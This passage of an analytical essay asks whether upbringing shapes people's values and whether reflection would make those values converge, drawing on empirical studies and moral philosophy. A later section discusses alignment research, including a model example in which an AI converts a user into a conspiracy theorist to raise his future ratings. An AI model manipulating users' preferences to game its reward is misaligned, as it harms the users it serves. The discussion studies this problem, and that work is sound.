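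Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They considered China more democratic but were warier of unlimited democracy and free markets, as the government had wanted. On a question about trust in local government, with answers from 1 to 5, the share who chose 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. The most common answer was still 3, chosen by 48 percent of students under the old curriculum and 45 percent under the new one. The new textbooks therefore shifted only a minority of students, by about one point.

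The reform did not shift every attitude as intended. Changes in students' sense of national and ethnic identity were too small to distinguish from chance. The books encouraged concern for the environment, but students' attitudes moved slightly the other way, perhaps because the books also promoted economic growth. The evidence on behaviour was also mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but no more likely to have worked with members of ethnic minorities, and their political activity had not changed significantly.

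Some evidence suggests that the students were not just giving the answers they thought safe. Cantoni and colleagues avoided taboo subjects and questions that resembled exam questions, and 65 percent of the students rated their trust in local government at 3 or below. Students who disliked risk reacted no differently from the rest, though they might have if fear had produced the answers. The sample is a greater limitation, because only 18.6 percent of those invited took part and all of them had got into one of China's most selective universities. The effect on a farmer's child who left school at sixteen could be larger, smaller or different in kind.

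Cantoni and colleagues also mention Vasiliki Fouka's research on the early twentieth-century United States, where policies meant to assimilate German-Americans backfired. A reaction norm can slope in the opposite direction to what a government expects.

### Communism and recessions

Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans to study a larger change in upbringing in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007). From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist system that taught them to expect a great deal from the state. In surveys from 1997 and 2002, they were more likely than West Germans to want the government to provide for people in old age, sickness and unemployment, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income and similar circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest. It was shrinking,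 and the researchers estimated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

Some of the difference in attitudes may be older than communism, however, or may reflect who stayed in the East. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann found in 2020 that the regions on either side of the later border already differed in many social and economic respects before the Second World War. About a fifth of the East German population also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random selection. It would be harder to explain why the two groups later became more alike in either of these ways.

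In *Growing Up in a Recession* (2014), Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo matched answers to a long-running American survey with economic conditions in the region where each person had lived as a young adult. A recession can hit one region and spare another, so they could compare people of the same age from different regions. Those who had lived through a severe recession between about 18 and 25 were more likely to think that success depends on luck and to support government redistribution, and the effect lasted for years.

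These experiences fall around the end of upbringing, under the convention that it ends in early adulthood. The study gives some evidence that people's outlook stays open to influence until then, but it doesn't show whether a recession at age six would have had a similar effect.

### What the researchers measured

The four views of a person's good depend on what the person cares about for its own sake, which is not exactly what any of these studies measured. The researchers recorded how people ranked abstract goals, shared out toys or answered questions about policy.

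The difference between values and attitudes matters most in politics, because political attitudes depend heavily on beliefs. Imagine two sisters who both think that hard work should pay. The older sister left school during a boom and saw hard workers prosper, while the younger left during a recession and saw them lose their jobs. The younger now supports higher taxes on the rich and the older opposes them, but they may disagree only about how often effort succeeds, not about what is fair. Their reaction norm is steep for the attitude to taxes but may be flat for the underlying value.

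Some of the clearest effects of the Chinese textbooks were also changes of belief. How common bribery is in China is a question of fact, and a student who trusts officials because of a mistake about bribery might stop trusting them after learning the truth. Doubts about unlimited democracy are harder to classify. They may rest on predictions about how well it works, on the importance a person gives to order, or on both. (Whether such differences would survive full information and reflection is a separate question from how large they are now.)

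The mentoring trial comes closer to measuring a basic value, since children who give away tokens get fewer toys for themselves. But a child might share because they care about the other child, learned the habit from the mentor, or want to look kind in front of the interviewer. The effect after two years makes a passing wish to please a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out habit. Trust, one component of the score, is again largely a belief about other people.

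Questionnaires like those in the twin studies include direct questions about broad aims, but they are better at recording how people differ than what they have in common. If everyone in a sample wants to be free of pain, a twin study has no variation to divide between genes and environment. They could all share the wish because it would develop after any upbringing, or because they all learned it in the same way. Lewontin makes the general point that an environment may seem to have little effect either because organisms don't respond to it or because it hardly varied.

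### The shape of the mapping

The evidence for a steep slope is strongest for political and economic attitudes and for trust in institutions. Textbooks, a recession or a system of government can shift these, sometimes for decades. Upbringing probably also largely explains broader cultural differences. According to Uchiyama and colleagues, Western countries score unusually high on individualism, and cultural differences between neighbouring countries are about ten times as large as genetic ones. They also cite a finding that people of different religions in one country are psychologically more alike than people of one religion in different countries. A person's country seems to shape them in ways that don't depend on what their own church or family teaches.

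Children's generosity towards strangers seems to respond to the company they keep, at least at around the age of eight, but the size of the overall slope is unknown. A child is awake for roughly 100,000 hours before turning eighteen, and the mentors took up 92 of them. If every further 92 hours had the same effect, spending a tenth of a childhood with a mentor would raise a child's prosociality by about 30 standard deviations, which is absurd. The effect of each extra hour must shrink at some point, but a trial that changes a thousandth of a childhood can't show where.

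The values that change least with upbringing are probably certain very general priorities. In 2001, Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how teachers in 56 countries and students in 54 ranked ten kinds of value. Benevolence, meaning care for the people one is close to, was consistently among the most important, and power was among the least. All of these people had years of schooling, so the agreement might be weaker across the full range of upbringings in human history. The rankings are also averages, and communities that rank benevolence first can still disagree about who deserves it.

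Within one Western country, being raised by one ordinary family rather than another also seems to affect a child's broad priorities less than many parents expect. The person in the running example might therefore have given cohesion much the same weight if the family next door had raised them. The twin studies don't show whether a childhood in a war or a sect would make as little difference, because hardly any of the twins had one.

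Researchers are unlikely to fill that gap by experiment. They may give a child a mentor, but nobody would let them assign children to hunger, terror or thirteen years of indoctrination. The few trials that involve severe deprivation take children out of it. In Bucharest, researchers drew lots to decide which children in orphanages would move to foster families, and in 2007 they reported that those who moved had developed better intellectually. Researchers can also study children raised in wars or sects, but these children's families often differed from other families before the war reached them or before they joined the sect, and only the children who survived or got out can later answer a survey.

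Even a perfect experiment would give only averages. If danger raises the weight on cohesion by 0.4 in half of the children and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.2, though no child's weight rises by that amount. If it raises the weight by 0.3 in half and lowers it by 0.3 in the others, the average is zero, although every child has changed. The textbooks' apparent lack of influence on national identity could hide such a pattern. Researchers can look for groups that respond differently, as Kosse and colleagues did with the children of less prosocial mothers, but the result for each group is still an average over many genotypes.

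Lewontin concluded that nobody can measure human reaction norms for complex traits, since nobody can be raised twice. For values, this is hardest where the philosophical views disagree most. Applying the combination view requires knowing what a particular person would have valued after each of many upbringings, including some that no child has ever had. Using the legitimate-upbringing view to replace an indoctrinated person's values requires the same knowledge, but for fewer upbringings. The actual-upbringing view starts from the person as they were in fact raised, and one can at least ask that person what they value.

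## Whether reflection removes the differences that upbringing makes

If reflection removed the differences that upbringing makes, so that R(f(g, e)) was the same for every upbringing e, the steepness of a person's reaction norm would hardly matter. The actual-upbringing and legitimate-upbringing views would then give the same answer, whichever upbringings E contains. The combination view would average identical numbers, so its weights would make no difference. The conditional-rule view would still be a separate claim about what "human values" refers to, but its mapping would give the same idealized values for every upbringing.

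A single exception violates this condition, but weaker versions are often enough. For the restrictive law, every version of the invented person only has to end up on the same side of 0.5. The legitimate-upbringing view requires agreement only within E. The condition also applies to one genotype at a time, so one person's possible selves could converge even if humanity as a whole did not.

### Three ways reflection could go

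The person starts with a weight of 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9 on group cohesion, depending on their upbringing. The table gives the weight after five rounds of reflection under three invented versions of R.

| Upbringing | Start | Halfway to 0.4 each round | 3w² − 2w³ each round | Halfway to own standard each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.2 | 0.394 | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Threatened | 0.6 | 0.406 | 0.972 | 0.697 |
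| Indoctrinating | 0.9 | 0.416 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

In the first version, each round halves the distance between the person's weight and 0.4. The gap between the highest and lowest weights falls from 0.7 to about 0.02. The indoctrinated version still supports the law after two rounds, at 0.525, but opposes it after three. With a common point of 0.55 instead of 0.4, all three would have ended up supporting the law. So anyone who expects this kind of convergence also has to explain why it leads to that particular point.

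In the second version, reflection turns a weight w into 3w² − 2w³. Something like this could happen if people reflect by making their outlook more consistent. Someone who mostly favours freedom might decide that their remaining sympathy for restrictions is an unjustified exception and drop it, while someone who mostly favours cohesion might drop their remaining sympathy for freedom. After five rounds, the threatened and indoctrinated versions of the person, which began 0.3 apart, nearly agree, while the secure and threatened versions, which began 0.4 apart, are almost as far apart as they can be. A person who starts at exactly 0.5 stays there, but people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 move towards opposite extremes, although they follow the same procedure and neither makes a mistake.

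In the third version, upbringing also sets the standards that people use when they reflect. The secure version might trust their sympathy for the individuals whom the law would harm, and the threatened version might ask what has kept communities alive in wartime. The indoctrinated version checks every conclusion against the doctrine. If these standards favour weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 1, more reflection moves each version closer to its own weight, and the gap between the lowest and highest grows to almost 0.9. To get a single answer, somebody would have to choose one set of standards for all three, which is much like choosing an upbringing.

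Real people also influence one another, and models of this can have similar outcomes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes three such models. If people keep averaging their opinions with their neighbours', a well-connected population reaches consensus. If they listen only to people who hold similar opinions, the population splits into groups. If everyone stays partly attached to their original opinion, disagreement lasts. Suppose three people with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 each repeatedly move to the midpoint between the group's average and their own original weight. They settle at about 0.38, 0.58 and 0.73, which halves the gaps between them. Without the attachment, they would all reach about 0.567, but only because that was their average at the start.

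### Smith's case for convergence

A moral realist can say that people who reflect well converge because they are discovering the same truth. Michael Smith gave one form of this answer in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of them would want them to do it. This version has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well. Deliberating well includes looking for general desires that explain and support the particular ones, and dropping desires that don't fit.

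So far this resembles Railton's adviser. But Smith also thought that reasons are not relative to the person who has them. When two people argue over whether there is reason to keep a promise in certain circumstances, they think they are discussing the same question. If their fully rational selves wanted different things, that question would have no answer. Smith therefore held that claims about reasons can be true only if the desires of all fully rational people would converge.

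His evidence that they would converge was partly historical. People once disagreed as stubbornly about slavery and women's rights as they now do about other issues, and moral argument helped many of them reach agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis. It is an induction from the arguments people have actually had to those that fully rational people would have.

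The induction works only if argument produced the agreement. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), give examples of agreement that had other causes. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pressured the Church intensely. In 1890, the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries gave up the slave trade because Britain pressed them to. Many children who grew up after these changes never needed persuading, because they learned the new view from the start. Upbringing can therefore produce the agreement that Smith takes as evidence that reflection would overcome the effects of upbringing.

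Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) argues that Smith does not adequately support either the claim that reasons require convergence or the claim that we can expect it. The first claim also makes Smith's theory fragile, because one rational dissenter would be enough to break the convergence it requires. Gilbert Harman described a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm his victims and makes no obvious error in reasoning. Smith replied that such a man is intellectually arrogant, because he keeps his opinion although nearly everyone disagrees with him. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate and that Smith's condition requires unanimity.

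In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects one part of his earlier book's view, its account of what makes intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) open to rational criticism. He now looks for the answer in what it is to be an agent. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) defends two moral principles on this basis, one similar to a deontological principle and the other to a consequentialist one. If every agent had to accept both, no upbringing could make them optional, but people from secure and threatened childhoods might still weigh them against each other differently.

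### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street thinks reflection has to start from values the person already has. On her account, a person's reasons are whatever follows from their own values together with the facts. Reflection can show that one value conflicts with others, but a value survives if nothing else the person cares about counts against it. The values a person starts with are contingent, and someone who started with very different values would have different reasons.

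Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose strange values fit together perfectly. One is a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. Another is Derek Parfit's man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't mind what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Many philosophers think this man is plainly irrational, whatever else he wants. Street replies that he is hard to imagine properly, because a real person would almost certainly have other concerns that conflict with the indifference.

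If the man starts to care about his pain when Tuesday begins at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, as Street points out. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, agrees that such a change complicates the case and proposes a different reading from the two she considers. A man who stayed indifferent throughout Tuesday would have no such conflict, but it would be less clear that anything bad happens to him.

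Caligula is the more useful case because his values harm other people and he would not regret them. If Street is right about him, information and consistency can't guarantee that people's values converge, and Smith needs a richer idea of rationality that already rules out some starting points. But no ordinary childhood is known to produce a perfectly coherent Caligula. Ernest, the minister who wants women to obey, presumably also loves his aunt and dislikes bullying, so someone arguing with him could appeal to those attitudes. Street's view leaves open the empirical question of whether all human upbringings leave people with enough in common to converge.

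### Honour in the American South

Doris and Stich (2012), in *As a Matter of Fact*, try to answer part of that question by examining a real disagreement over violence between white Americans in the North and the South, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had studied. These groups share a language, a country and many beliefs. If even they would go on disagreeing under ideal conditions, people from more distant cultures probably would too.

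Nisbett and Cohen argued that the American South has a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass looks weak enough to bully. Such cultures tend to develop where people live by herding, because animals are easy to steal and the law is often far away. Many early white settlers in the South came from herding regions of Britain. Herding has mostly disappeared from the South, but the attitudes have lasted, partly because parents pass them on. White southern men are more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings that start with an argument, but not in killings during robberies.

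In one experiment, employers around the country received a letter from a supposed job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan with one conviction. In some letters he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In others he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies the researchers analysed, southern employers responded more warmly to the killer than northern ones did, but the two groups treated the car thief alike. One southern employer called the killing "just an unfortunate incident" and invited him to visit.

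In the other experiment, at the University of Michigan, white male students from both regions gave a saliva sample and then walked down a narrow corridor. There, a man working for the researchers bumped into each student and called him an "asshole". A second sample showed that testosterone and cortisol, which is associated with stress, had risen a lot among the southerners and much less among the northerners.

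Doris and Stich ask whether the standard idealizing conditions would remove this difference. Impartiality probably wouldn't, since a southerner can think that any man in the applicant's position would have had the same excuse. Better information might not either, because both groups can agree about what happened in the bar and that the man's words were an insult, and still disagree about what an insult justifies. Doris and Stich accept that southerners might change their minds if they vividly understood how much violence the code causes. But southerners might instead decide that honour is worth the violence, and Doris and Stich think realists have to show that they wouldn't.

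The experiments support this conclusion only indirectly. A student whose testosterone rises may still judge it wrong to throw a punch, and the employers wrote ordinary business letters and had not spent years reflecting on honour. The studies are good evidence that a regional upbringing can produce a difference that doesn't come from confusion about the facts of a case, but much weaker evidence about how long that difference would survive serious reflection. Someone who moved from Alabama to Boston at twenty and spent decades arguing about honour would be a better test.

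### Ten metres and a hundred miles

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would converge even with the help of superintelligent advisers. Two people who start in the same spot are still close together after each walks ten metres in any direction, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. People have barely started reflecting on morality, and moral reflection may be partly a random walk of this kind.

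If so, R might not give a single answer even for one upbringing. Suppose the secure version of the person reflects twice from the same starting point, for fifty rounds each time, and chance moves their weight up or down by 0.05 in each round. If nothing limits the weights, the two results will typically be about 0.5 apart. A defender of convergence would say that errors cancel out because good arguments pull people back towards the truth. This is plausible in arithmetic, but in ethics it assumes that there is a moral truth for arguments to pull people towards.

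Forethought's essay also explains why present agreement may mislead us. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. A person who cares only about pleasure and one who cares only about satisfying preferences can both support a new hospital. Once technology lets them optimize for exactly what they want, the first might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss that the second would think almost worthless.

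MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trouble whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct morality may be so alien that people refuse to learn it, or learn it and don't care. If it is false, ethics has many "free parameters" that facts and logic leave open, such as which kinds of experience are best and how to trade one good against another. Idealization also has free parameters, because people have to decide how much to trust their first intuitions, how much simplicity counts in favour of a theory, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. Upbringing could easily influence all of these choices, as in the third version of R.

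Their standard is demanding, however, because they ask whether people with power would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, which they consider a very narrow target. Two people who disagree about the best possible use of a galaxy may still agree that a curfew is a bad idea. The essay therefore gives stronger reasons to doubt complete convergence than to doubt agreement on ordinary political questions.

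*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a LessWrong post, argues that the more CEV extrapolates people's values, the harder it will be to find what they share. Its example is a Marxist and a libertarian, who may treat their neighbours in much the same way but vote differently and have completely incompatible plans for the universe. The post suggests finding the shared values before extrapolating. A commenter replied that people have become more cooperative over time, so extrapolation could just as well make agreement easier.

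The result can depend on whether the versions are combined before or after reflection. Suppose the secure and threatened versions of the invented person each get a weight of 0.45 in the combination, the indoctrinated version gets 0.1, and reflection follows the second version of R. If the versions are combined first, their combined weight on cohesion is 0.45. Reflection then reduces it to 0, and the person opposes the law. If each version reflects first, their weights on cohesion become close to 0, 1 and 1. The combined weight is then about 0.55, so the person supports the law.

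In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* about the essay's series, Moorhouse said that hopes of reaching a great future through idealized reflection were weaker than they looked but "not totally doomed". One reader compared society to a ship already at sea, and asked why anyone should steer for a tiny island they will probably miss when they could improve the ship. People who expect convergence to fail have made several similar proposals.

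### Acting only where the results agree

One cautious rule is to act only when every version of a person would approve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a similar rule in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for AI systems that can change what their users want. The versions in their model are those a person could still become, rather than products of different childhoods, but the same problems arise.

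In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first day at −100, but that day turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further day at +100. A system that has to maximize Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time will convert him whenever it has at least three days, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Bob as he is now would never want to see the material, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would always want to see it, even if he later lost interest.

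Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any influence they end up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in their first values |
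| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Can't help them do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May allow almost no action |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Less capable, and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version, as in CEV | Somebody has to choose it |
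| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

The last objective, the cautious rule, allows only plans that are "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name), meaning that every version of the person likes them at least as much as having the system do nothing. Among these plans, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, the only acceptable plan is to do nothing.

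The rule also favours the status quo. The secure version of the invented person would veto introducing the restrictive law, and the threatened version would veto repealing it. Two countries with identical citizens could therefore keep opposite laws forever while both followed the rule correctly.

Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also noticed that people can react differently to the same numbers when the story changes. If the AI were teaching Bob to enjoy something worthwhile that he now dislikes, many people would want it to go ahead. We can't tell education from manipulation by the numbers alone, just as we can't tell a good upbringing from a bad one by the value mapping f. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wants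 are changing, even though they have no general theory of how to do it.

### Accepting that some questions have no answer

Another response is to accept that idealized values are partly indeterminate. If every version of the person would end up wanting friends and hating torture, then friends are good for that person and torture is bad, whatever their upbringing. If the versions end up disagreeing about the restrictive law, there may be no fact about which side the person really favours, just as there may be no exact number of hairs below which someone is bald.

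People still have to make decisions, and a parliament can't pass an indeterminate law. For choices about their own life, a person could go by their actual values without claiming that these have more authority than the values they might have had. This leads to much the same choices as the actual-upbringing view, but it is less satisfactory when people with different upbringings have to live with the same result.

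Those people can at least bargain, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trade is a more likely route to a very good future than convergence. In a small example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way and utilitarians could have all the other galaxies they can reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill adds that threats could spoil this, because a group might commit itself to producing things others hate unless they meet its demands. The secure and threatened versions of one person also can't trade, because they never both exist.

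In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go further and drop the search for shared ideal values. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up with one ethics, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry, and they think theories of AI safety can likewise do without convergence.

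They argue in part that standards of justification are themselves cultural. Some communities settle questions by experiment, some by scripture and some by asking their elders. People also can't easily tell which of their moral rules are widely shared and which are local, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. This is the third version of R, with communities in place of individuals.

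Leibo and colleagues would replace the question of how to align AI with human values by the question "How can we live together?" Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people cooperate without agreeing on what matters. For AI systems, they propose four principles: systems should take account of their context, communities should be able to adapt them, they should keep learning from feedback, and many overlapping authorities should govern them. (Their image for society is a patchwork quilt, which they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing one.)

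This is a sensible way to handle disagreement between adults, but it helps less with upbringing. Ruth's strict religious school is a community with its own norms, and an AI tutor adapted by the school would presumably teach obedience very well. Leibo and colleagues say that communities must respect wider social constraints, and that their approach doesn't mean "anything goes". Those constraints would have to determine how much a school may shape its pupils.

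### Governing how values form

One can set limits on how anyone may change a person's values instead of asking which values the person should end up with. Ammann's criteria for legitimate value change do this in general terms. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose five constraints for AI systems and also state most of them mathematically.

A system should not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants and their deeper commitments. The person should be able to look back at the end and approve of what happened. The system should not change their preferences too much or too fast, and should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

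The limit on influence compares the person's values with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention. It sets one cap on the difference at any time and another on the running total. Suppose the invented person would have kept a weight of 0.2 on cohesion, but an AI assistant moves it to 0.25 in the first month, 0.3 in the second and 0.35 in the third. The differences are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, which add up to 0.3. If the cap on the total is 0.25, the assistant exceeds it in the third month.

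Choosing the caps and the baseline also requires value judgments. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints are "not uniquely correct" and depend on normative choices. They also point out that a baseline of no intervention works badly if a person is already heading towards addiction or violence. Such a baseline hardly exists for a child, because a child whom nobody influenced would not develop normally. They suggest that an AI tutor could be compared with a human one, but Ruth's teachers and Hugh's would choose very different human tutors.

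The test of looking back has the same weakness as every endorsement test, since the system may have shaped the values the person uses to judge it. Ernest, for example, would approve of the seminary. The rule about keeping options open would also seem wrong to parents who think a good childhood permanently closes off some options.

Following a person's existing values to avoid influencing them can still influence them. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, each person has an AI assistant that learns their values and pulls them back towards the values they held in the past. If conditions change and this pull stays strong, people can get stuck with values that no longer suit their situation. An assistant that had learned its user's priorities during a war might help keep them at 0.6 long after the danger had passed. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer assistants whose influence adapts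 over time. They measure success by how well people's values fit their surroundings, though they say this isn't meant as an ethical standard and that resisting society can sometimes be a duty.

Kanwal and Tran defend this by saying that designers already make such choices, usually without saying so, and that stating them lets other people object. More people may also agree on rules about method than on rules about results. Ruth and Hugh will probably never agree on how much obedience matters, but both would be angry to learn that someone had lied to them to change their minds. Ruth might make an exception for lies told to protect a child's faith, and then they would disagree about the method too.
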